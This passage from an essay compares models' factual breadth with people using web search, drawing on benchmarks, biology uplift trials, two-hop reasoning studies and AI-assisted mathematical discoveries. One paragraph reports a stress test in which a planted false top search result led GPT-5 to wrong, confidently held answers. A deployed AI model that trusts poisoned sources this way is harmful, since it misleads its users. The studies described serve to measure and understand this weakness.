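Another model checked a sample of the articles by splitting each into up to ten claims and comparing these with Wikipedia's article on the subject. If Wikipedia had no article, the model used pages from 133 selected websites. It marked each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. *LLMPEDIA*, a second paper by the pair, from September 2026, reports that the public audit covered 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. The next table shows results for GPT-5-mini, in percent.

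| Subjects | Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from Vannevar Bush | Wikipedia | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Three links away | Wikipedia | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| Six links away | Wikipedia | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| Random sample, in Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| Random sample, not in Wikipedia | Selected websites | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |

Wikipedia covered 567 of the 1,000 subjects in the random sample, and the selected websites had usable evidence on 311 of the other 433. The remaining 122 are in neither row. Some of them may not exist, because a model can write an article about something it has invented, as Saeed and Razniewski warn.

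They contrast the 68.4% with the scores above 90% that leading models get on MMLU, but the two figures measure different things. Every right answer counts on MMLU, whereas here a true claim counts as unverifiable if the Wikipedia article leaves it out. If the verdicts are correct, anywhere from 68.4% to nearly 99% of the claims about subjects in Wikipedia could be true.

Saeed and Razniewski believe that as the model moves to obscure subjects, it states more facts that the evidence doesn't cover, but not more falsehoods. In one example that supports this, Wikipedia confirmed only four of ten claims about the annual meeting of a linguistics association, but other websites confirmed five of the remaining six. Still, models recall rare facts less reliably, so some of the unverifiable claims are probably false. The second paper acknowledges that the evidence can't distinguish obscure knowledge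 from plausible hallucination.

The task also helps explain the low share of refuted claims. A model writing an article can leave out facts it hasn't learned, while each question on a test like AA-Omniscience is about one particular fact.

The three models' encyclopedias cover very different subjects. Only 7.3% of all the subjects in their first 120,000 articles appear in all three. Each encyclopedia is therefore only a sample of what its model can write about, and a missing article doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

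Saeed and Razniewski also compared GPT-5-mini with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generated with AI. On 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited subjects, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 79.1% of Grokipedia's, although Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long, so they may include more details that Wikipedia omits.

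GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia is a worse reference work than Wikipedia. Readers of Wikipedia can usually follow a footnote to the source, but the model wrote from memory, and some of its subjects may be fictitious. The model's advantage is that it can write a new article on request.

### A question that no page answers

Suppose a woman in La Paz, about 3,600 metres above sea level, wants to bake a cake using a recipe from Hamburg for a round tin 26 centimetres across. Her tray measures 30 by 40 centimetres, and one of her guests is allergic to eggs. There are web pages about baking at high altitude, resizing a cake and replacing eggs, but probably none that covers all three.

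If she uses a search engine, she has to know that altitude matters, or she won't search for it. The search engine ranks pages, and she decides which to trust. She may find that they conflict, because advice for high altitudes often includes adding an extra egg. She also has to work out that the tray's area is 1,200 square centimetres and the tin's is 531, so she needs about 2.3 times as much of everything for a cake of the same depth. Finally, she has to check that the changes make sense together.

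If she describes the whole situation to a model, it can raise the altitude problem without being asked, identify the conflict over eggs and write one adjusted recipe.

| Step | Search engine (list of links) | Model answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting what matters | User | Model, if the user describes the situation |
| Selecting sources | Search engine ranks, user chooses | Training determines what the model draws on |
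| Combining them | User | Model |
| Applying them to the case | User | Model |
| Checking the reasoning | User | Model in part, then user |
| Trying the result | User | User |

A model with web access can also choose the search terms and read the pages. Search engines now often show a model's summary above their links, so the two columns increasingly describe parts of the same product.

The comparison between a language model and a library stops holding when knowledge has to be combined and applied, because a library's readers must do that themselves. Watson did a little of both when it split a clue and joined the answers, but it produced only a name or a short phrase. Writing a recipe for a particular party is closer to the kind of problem that Watson failed at in hospitals.

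A model can perform all these steps and still get some wrong. If it had a 90% chance of getting each of four steps right, and one mistake spoiled the result, it would succeed only 66% of the time. The steps also vary in difficulty, and models can miss problems with the question itself, such as many of the false assumptions in Quantum-Audit. Checking is easier when something outside the model can show that an answer is wrong, as Bun's tests did.

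A woman baking a cake in La Paz can't test a recipe until the cake comes out of the oven. With a search engine, she can at least see who wrote the advice on altitude and whether other bakers agree. A recipe that a model writes from memory saves her the work of combining the pages, but she can't tell from it which part came from an experienced baker and which part the model got wrong. Researchers can measure how well people combine pages themselves by giving them a search engine in experiments.

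## People with search access as the baseline

The argument for a search-assisted baseline is that people look things up at work. A pharmacist checks drug interactions in a database, and a lawyer searches for precedents. An employer deciding whether to pay for a model wants to know what it adds to the search engine the staff already have. If someone with a browser finds the same answers, the model's breadth saves time but doesn't make anything new possible.

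The argument against this baseline is that the score measures the person and the web together. Someone who has never heard of the Arkansas farm in AA-Omniscience may find its county online within minutes, and she would get credit for a fact that somebody else recorded and published. If she ties with a model that answers from its weights, both can reach the facts, but she still knows far fewer of them herself. Her score also depends on how long she is allowed to search. At ten minutes a question, AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions would take her 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work.

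### GPQA

The best-known test with this baseline is GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard to answer even with a search engine.

Two other specialists, who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field, tried each question, as did three skilled non-experts, who were typically specialists in another science. The non-experts could use the whole web, and Rein's team paid bonuses for right answers. The non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), while the specialists got 65%.

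With four options, blind guessing earns 25%. If the non-experts guessed whenever their search failed, they found the answer to (34 − 25) ÷ 75 = 12% of the questions. The same calculation gives 53% for the specialists. The 12% is a poor guide to how much search helps with ordinary questions, because the question writers wanted questions that search wouldn't help with.

Most published model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. People often quote the 34% and 65% alongside these scores, as Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* does, but both figures describe the full collection. Vals AI, a company that tests models, explains that Diamond consists of questions that the specialists answered correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. The non-experts therefore can't have scored more than 33.3% on Diamond, and probably scored well below that.

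Two other figures are cited for specialists' accuracy on Diamond. LabIndex, a website that lists benchmark results, gives 81.3%. The selection rule would make this 100% if Rein's team had applied it strictly, so they presumably made exceptions, perhaps for specialists who saw their mistake afterwards. The figure is still inflated, because the specialists' right answers determined which questions were included. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a page of test results, attributes a figure of 69.7% to the original paper, but this matches the score that OpenAI published in September 2024 for experts with PhDs whom it had recruited to answer Diamond questions. Those experts had no part in choosing the questions, so their score is the most useful specialist score to compare with models' scores.

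| Score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled non-experts with web access | Full collection |
| 65% | Specialists in the field | Full collection |
| 81.3% | The same specialists | Diamond |
| 69.7% | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score that Artificial Analysis had measured on Diamond, 96.3%. That is about 27 points above OpenAI's experts and at least 63 above the non-experts. The model missed only about seven questions. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of Diamond's questions, or 16, may be invalid. If so, the model gave the official answer to several invalid questions. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

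A search tool could add less than four points to that score. Tools also add fairly little on Humanity's Last Exam. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that Seed 2.0, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved 50.2% of that exam without tools and 58.2% with them, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. MiniMax M2.5, another Chinese model, gained 5.8 points.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives a range of 30 to 35 minutes per question for the non-experts. At that rate, one person would need 99 to 116 hours, or two and a half to three working weeks, to answer all 198 Diamond questions. In the tests on the UK Government BEIS page, Gemini 3 Pro completed 197 of them in 70 minutes and scored 92.9%. The person would take at least 85 times as long, although the testing software may have sent the model many questions at once.

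Nobody in Rein's experiment answered every GPQA question, so even the search-assisted score combines different people's answers. As a rough estimate for one person, a physicist who got 65% in her own field and 34% in each of the other two would average 44% if the three fields counted equally. GPQA is also a narrow test of breadth, since it covers only three sciences. Adding law and music theory would pull the physicist's average closer to 34%.

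### BrowseComp

GPQA's questions require understanding that a quick search doesn't supply. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests the ability to search. Each of its 1,266 questions has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. To answer one, a person must name a school from clues that include a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. When OpenAI gave the questions to people, they solved under a third of them within two hours.

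Models have since scored much higher. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites reported scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These results depend partly on the software around the model. In *LiveBrowseComp*, where every model used the same simple setup, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged only 61.4%.

*LiveBrowseComp* suggests that models often recall the answer and use the web only to confirm it. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions in at least one of four attempts without tools, and search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4% without tools but gained 49.4 points from search. A high BrowseComp score can therefore come from good recall, good searching or both.

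To separate the two, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depended on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw, so that fact was unlikely to be in the models' training data. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The researchers also had people who hadn't written any of the questions attempt both sets using web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The next table shows, in percent, their scores and those of six of the 11 models.

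| | BrowseComp | Questions on recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| People with web search | 30 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 |

GPT-5.4's lead over people fell from 42 points to 12, and three of the 11 models did slightly worse than people. On this evidence, most of the models' advantage on BrowseComp came from what they already knew. The remaining lead may be overstated, because the researchers discarded new questions that people found easy (any that one of three test solvers answered within 30 minutes) but not those that models found easy. The models could also run small programs, while the people had only web search.

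In another experiment, researchers removed every document supporting the right answers from a searchable collection. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without tools, but only 6.2% when they searched this collection. The researchers conclude that the models rely on the web to confirm their answers and do badly without that confirmation. This criticism may be partly unfair, because an assistant that finds no support for its guess has some reason to doubt it, even when the guess is right. Starting from a guess is also reasonable. A historian does the same when she searches for a name she already suspects, but her guesses are good only in her own field, and a model can make useful guesses in many. Factual breadth therefore makes a model a better searcher on most topics, though not on very recent news.

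The language of the web pages also affects accuracy. Lee and colleagues had native speakers check 300 questions that require Korean websites. GPT-5.5 got 45.7% of them right, far below its BrowseComp score, though each model could make only ten searches per question. Models that Korean developers built in a government-funded programme got at most 10.3% right.

A searcher also has to decide which pages to believe. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used four imaginary webs with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly under normal conditions. When the top result of its first search was a plausible false article, its accuracy fell to 18.2%, even though it could still read an unlimited number of true articles. The models rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and they stayed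 confident in their wrong answers. The experiment used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may be more careful.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, specialists could search within their own fields, whereas GPQA's non-experts searched outside theirs. Its questions cover practical problems in virology research, and the organisers matched the questions to each virologist's sub-field. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

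The virologists averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them. A low score doesn't necessarily mean poor knowledge, because an answer counts only if it selects every true statement from a list and no false ones. A virologist who judges nine of ten statements correctly gets no credit for that question. Random guessing succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

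This result challenges the idea that models know many subjects but none as well as a specialist. However, it dates from 2025 and covers only written questions. A model that outscores virologists on troubleshooting questions may not be as good at running experiments, where people notice problems that nobody has described to them.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave the same test to people with little or no experience of complex biology. The participants used either ordinary web search or 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also used a second test with the same format, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Scores are in percent.

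| Group | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with web search | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Specialists with web search | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| Novices with models | 27.7 | 41.3 |

Novices with only search did little better than chance on short lists, but novices with models outscored the specialists. On a third test, of molecular biology, the specialists scored 32.5% and the novices with models 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. The novices often scored lower than they would have by copying the model's answers, presumably because they couldn't tell when to trust it.

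Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The samples were small, with only ten people taking the short-answer tests. The specialists had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what the study calls ample time. But extra time didn't help the novices who had only search, whose scores stayed largely flat as they worked.

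### Trials of models against search

It is easier to test people on written questions than on the practical work those questions describe. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of such practical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five practical tasks. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no teacher. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the ordinary web alone or the web together with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

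Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the web (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't establish which group was better. The confidence interval for the chance of success with models extends from a quarter of the web-only chance to 2.6 times that chance.

The results on individual tasks slightly favour the models. People with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit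 of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while the people with models came to think theirs had helped less.

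Models from the same year helped novices several times as much in Zhang's tests as in Hong's laboratory. One reason is that the laboratory work required competence, including manual skill that a novice can pick up more easily from a video than from text. The models also gave wrong details on one task, and the novices couldn't spot the errors. The length of the trial may also have reduced the models' advantage in access to facts, because people with 156 hours can slowly find on the web what they could have learned from a model on the first day. These results are for models from mid-2025, and no trial of this kind has yet tested models from late 2026.

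Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 people who used either a language model or ordinary web search to learn about a topic. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reproduces part of their abstract, which proposes that people who learn from a model's summary risk developing shallower knowledge, even when the core facts are the same. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn by finding sources and putting them together, and that a summary spares them this work.

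Participants then wrote advice on their topic, and 1,501 other people judged it without knowing how the writers had done their research. The judges found the advice based on models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to InfoDocket's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that people who used web search also cared more about what they learned than those who relied on chatbots. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier trial in which people researching with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those using a search engine but engaged with the subject in less depth.

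These findings don't contradict the novices' high scores in Zhang's study, because a person can hand in a better answer while understanding less of it. But according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, Melumad and Yun's participants earned the same whether their advice was good or bad. People who had to act on what they learned might have questioned the model more.

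### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test would give people and models equal tools. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) comes close. It gave three people the same instructions and collection of US Treasury documents as the models, and tested them on 30 questions. The people averaged 51.1% when they received the relevant pages and 34.6% when they had to find them, so much of the difficulty lay in the search. A fair test should also allow people and models the same number of attempts. In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), human evaluators whose answer was wrong could keep working for up to two hours, a second chance that a model with a single attempt doesn't have.

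Ordinary search is becoming hard to provide to a control group, because search engines now add AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a version of Google's results without the summaries, and Hong and colleagues blocked access to language models on the laptops and the network. Both measures make the experiment cleaner but the baseline less like the way people now search.

Time limits can reverse the result of a comparison between people and models. *VeriWeb* (2025) expects people to score close to 100% on its web research tasks, since people found the official answers in sessions of one to two hours. With 12 minutes per task, about as long as some of the AI agents took, people completed between 1% and 47% of the tasks, depending on the task group. A claim that models beat people at such tasks means little without the time people were allowed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025),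 a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report both the time and the resources people were given.

The same standard recommends strong incentives, such as money for good results, because people who don't try hard produce a baseline that is too low. GPQA's bonuses meet this condition. Most of the people who took Zhang's written tests earned an hourly wage regardless of their score. That reduced the temptation to cheat, but it gave them less reason to spend another 20 minutes on a hard question.

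If test questions are public, a person with a search engine can find a leaked answer in seconds. A few of Zhang's participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on that exam early. It was also the only short-answer test on which novices with models clearly beat the best model alone, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues credit the collaboration between person and model, but the leak may have contributed. Publication made little difference on AA-Omniscience, where Artificial Analysis found that 86 models' scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. But those models answered without web access, so the result may not apply to people who can search.

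None of these experiments gave the same person a search engine and questions from a wide range of fields, so none measures the breadth of a single person with search access. Such a test would be affordable. Ten unpublished questions in each of ten fields, at 30 minutes each, would take one person 50 hours. Paying twenty people $50 an hour would cost $50,000 before bonuses, a tenth of the prize fund for Humanity's Last Exam. If people and models each answered half the questions in every field without the web, the results would also separate what they already knew from what they found by searching.

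## Whether broad knowledge leads to discoveries

Nearly all the tests so far have answers that somebody already knows. A person who had memorised the facts of every field might also notice connections that specialists miss. Under some definitions, a model must make discoveries of this kind to count as superhuman.

### Patel's question

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised almost all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

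Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He said the models drew the kind of connections an ordinary person would, as when they wrote a sonnet in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, but weren't yet skilled enough to combine what they knew. He couldn't really explain why their lead in knowledge hadn't already led to a discovery. He thought biology was especially promising because discoveries there depend on knowing many things, whereas a physicist has to think up a formula.

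The economist Alex Tabarrok answered with a quip in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He was less sure by February 2025, when he relayed Patel's report in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* that nobody had given a good answer. Patel was still asking the question in April 2025.

Another common reply is that people also miss such connections, even when they know the relevant facts. Millions of people looked at accurate maps of the Atlantic without concluding that the continents had once fitted together. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace saw that nature could do the selecting. These examples don't fully answer Patel, though, because none of those farmers knew even a thousandth of what a model knows, and nobody can say what a person with that much knowledge would have noticed.

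### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made a discovery of the kind Patel had in mind, using only published papers. Some of them dealt with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. They reported that patients' blood tended to be thick and their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped easily. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. No paper had suggested this, and the two groups of researchers hardly cited each other.

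In this pattern, one paper shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and no paper connects the two findings. To look for more cases, a researcher can start with a disease (C), list the bodily changes that papers connect with it (B), search for substances that affect those changes (A), and cross out any substance that papers already mention alongside the disease. The remaining substances are guesses that somebody has to test. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

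A language model may be trained on both groups of papers and still not make the link, because predicting a sentence about fish oil never requires information about Raynaud's. Asking a current model whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's wouldn't show whether it can make the link itself, because its training data almost certainly includes text about Swanson's work. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1986.

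In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern attributes models' lack of discoveries to two limitations. Their weights don't change with use, so they can't build on their own ideas, and he knows of no person with comparable amnesia who produced a major novelty. They also never think without a prompt, whereas people's minds wander and sometimes find a connection. He suggests imitating this with a program that repeatedly picks two facts at random, has one model look for a link between them and a second judge the result, and saves the good ideas for later rounds. The method depends on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce.

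Almost no pairs of facts lead to a discovery, so the search is expensive. Gwern suggests that it might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use. The encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory gives a rough idea of the total. It covers a million subjects and cost about a third of a cent per article. The subjects form 500 billion pairs, and a short essay on each pair would cost about $1.75 billion at the same rate. Starting from a single disease, as Swanson did, would leave a million pairs and cost about $3,500.

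Recognising the good ideas is harder. Suppose one pair in a million contains a real discovery, and the judging model wrongly approves one bad idea in a thousand. Its list for that disease would contain about 1,000 false leads for every true one. A false lead in medicine might take months of laboratory work to rule out, but a computer can reject a faulty mathematical proof in minutes if someone has written it in a form the computer can check.

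### Joining two separately learned facts

Researchers have tested the basic step, getting from A to C through B, with "two-hop" questions, which are meant to require combining two facts. Real facts make poor material for these questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer correctly only because it saw her name near "United States" in training.

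Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included 450 similar examples with immediate answers.

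The order in which the network stores facts doesn't seem to be the only cause of the failure. A transformer works through its layers in sequence, so it can't use Hay's birthplace if it passes the layer that stores it before it has identified Hay. But about half the pairs should have been in the right order by luck, and the model should have succeeded on those if order were the only problem. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed.

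The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They also had some success when one fact was real and the other invented. For instance, after training on the statement that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, a model might name Scala's creator. On average, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing anything first. It could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so if it had always combined them it would have answered about 64% correctly, roughly three times as many as it did.

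Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network represents "Hay" differently as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then receives it as ordinary input. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) supports this explanation. Zhang and Chen invented two worlds of 500 entities each and trained small models on the facts of both, but included two-hop examples from only one. A standard transformer correctly answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about the other world.

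They next built networks that run the same layers twice and feed the result of the first pass into the second as an ordinary input word. Two of the three versions answered almost every question about the other world when training rewarded only the final answers. When they trained the networks to predict every word, as developers train language models, the best version reached an average of 78% and then got worse, although it still retained the separate facts. These networks had only about 3 million parameters, so the decline may not occur in large models.

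Size alone doesn't seem to help much. In a later experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li gave models the birth years of three people and told them which other people were born in the same years. The models then had to give the birth year of one of the others. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B, which did join facts from its prompt in the experiment with Russ and Hay, had trained on about 15 times as much text.

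The newest models can follow longer chains. In September 2026, Subramani posted an informal test on the web forum LessWrong comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with written reasoning switched off. One question was which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Other versions replaced "Belgrade" with a description that took more steps to work out. The table gives the percentage of right answers over 20 or 50 attempts.

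| How the question identified Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani suspects that Astra leads because of a looped design, which runs the same layers more than once. Looping may not be enough by itself, since a plain looped network did no better than a standard one in Zhang and Chen's experiment. Some of the facts in Subramani's questions may also have appeared together in the training data.

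People usually let frontier models write out their reasoning, so the models can combine two facts they recall if the question includes the links to follow, as each of these questions did. Patel's question is about finding the links without being given them, as Swanson did when he chose fish oil from thousands of substances.

### Erdős problem 1196

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand unsolved problems. Problem 1196, which he posed with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi in 1966, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, for example, but {2, 6} isn't. If every member n of such a set is at least x, the conjecture is that:

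sum of 1 ÷ (n log n) over the set ≤ 1 + an error that shrinks to zero as x grows

Jared Lichtman published the best earlier result in 2023, but it left a limit about 40% too high, according to heise online's *Creative solution*. In spring 2026, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem, as Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes and wrote it up in another 30, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. A computer has since verified the proof.

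The central idea is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. The chain starts from a huge random number and repeatedly divides by a prime or a power of a prime until it reaches 1, with probabilities that depend on the logarithms of the primes. From 12, for example, it divides by 2 with probability 28%, by 4 with 28% and by 3 with 44%. If the starting number is chosen suitably, the chance of landing on a large number n is close to 1 ÷ (n log n). Each number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can land on at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1, which gives the limit in the conjecture.

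The mathematician Terence Tao said the proof revealed a previously undescribed connection between Markov processes and the way whole numbers break down into factors. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, he announced a paper about it with seven co-authors, including Price and Lichtman. They believe mathematicians had overlooked the method since 1935, and they used it to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and to give a short proof of another result.

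This is close to what Patel asked for, a link specialists had missed between two bodies of knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the model found the link by knowing more than they did, because Markov chains and the distribution of primes are both standard university subjects, and Tao knows both extremely well. Specialists had apparently settled on a different first step and didn't look elsewhere, so the case also supports the reply that people miss connections between things they know.

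The 80 minutes suggest that the solution depended heavily on long reasoning. Tabarrok's quip was half right. Nobody had asked this question of a model that could answer it, but the answer wasn't simply stored in the model's weights. Other problems take more searching. Price said that number 851 needed more than 20 follow-up prompts and 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

GPT-5.4 Pro found the proof with fixed weights, so a model can produce something new without the continual learning that Gwern thought it might need. His point about prompts still holds, because Erdős and his colleagues had written the question and Price chose to give it to the model.

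### Sixty-eight problems, 722 manuscripts and an enzyme

News reports cover the problems that models solve and usually leave out the failures. Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems makes it possible to calculate a success rate. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, within a fixed budget. The model had the same broad knowledge for all 68, so that knowledge wasn't enough for the other 66, though the model might have solved more with a larger budget. The set leaves out problems that people and earlier models had already solved, so the 3% probably understates how well the model does on new mathematical questions in general.

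In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. For those, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem, so people have to read the statement to check. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even a correct proof may be of little interest, and experts will need time to judge so many. We can't infer much from the total about whether breadth or search produced the results unless we know how many problems the model attempted and how long it spent on each.

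The case from biology is disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the decisive observation came from the group's data, the model's broad knowledge may have helped interpret it but didn't supply it. A full record of what the researchers typed, and when, would probably settle most of the dispute.

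### Where discoveries have become more frequent

If broad knowledge were the main cause of discoveries, they should have become more frequent in most fields at about the same time, since a model has some knowledge of every field. METR's *Q* (August 2026) looked for such a change in public records and found that it was very uneven across fields.

Reports of security flaws in software rose sharply. The project behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. The count for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Progress in mathematics probably sped up too. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians had drawn up earlier, but METR calls this weak evidence. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, doubled between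 January and July, though this doesn't show how many are important.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of training a small language model. This is surprising because a computer can check most of these improvements automatically, just as it can check a Lean proof. Easy checking may therefore be necessary for rapid progress, but it isn't sufficient.

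The amount of searching may explain part of the difference. METR notes that companies have spent heavily on looking for security flaws, and Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of its model Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them. Other possible explanations are that AI companies keep their algorithms secret and that some kinds of discovery are easier to count. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

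The clearest results so far come from mathematics and software, where models can try many ideas and test them quickly. This pattern doesn't fit Amodei's suggestion that biology would gain most from broad knowledge.

### Predicting experiments

A scientist who can predict which experiments will work wastes less time on the others. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in language models with 405 questions from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025, which the models were unlikely to have read. Each question describes an experiment, and the model has to predict its result.

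The 15 models scored between 14% and 26% without web access, and human experts scored about 20%. Two fifths of the questions were multiple-choice, with three or four options. Someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score 10 to 13%, so the weakest models barely beat guessing.

The best models slightly outscored a pooled baseline of experts, who answered questions only from their own specialities, while each model answered questions from all 33 subfields. But the experts were much better at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. They got about 80% right when they considered a result very predictable without doing the experiment, and about 5% when they thought it impossible to predict. The models got roughly 20% right whatever confidence they reported.

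This makes the experts' predictions more useful than their average accuracy suggests. If every question fell into one of those two groups, an average of 20% would mean that a fifth of the questions were predictable. An expert could skip the experiment on those questions and be right four times out of five, but a laboratory relying on a model couldn't tell which of the model's predictions to trust.

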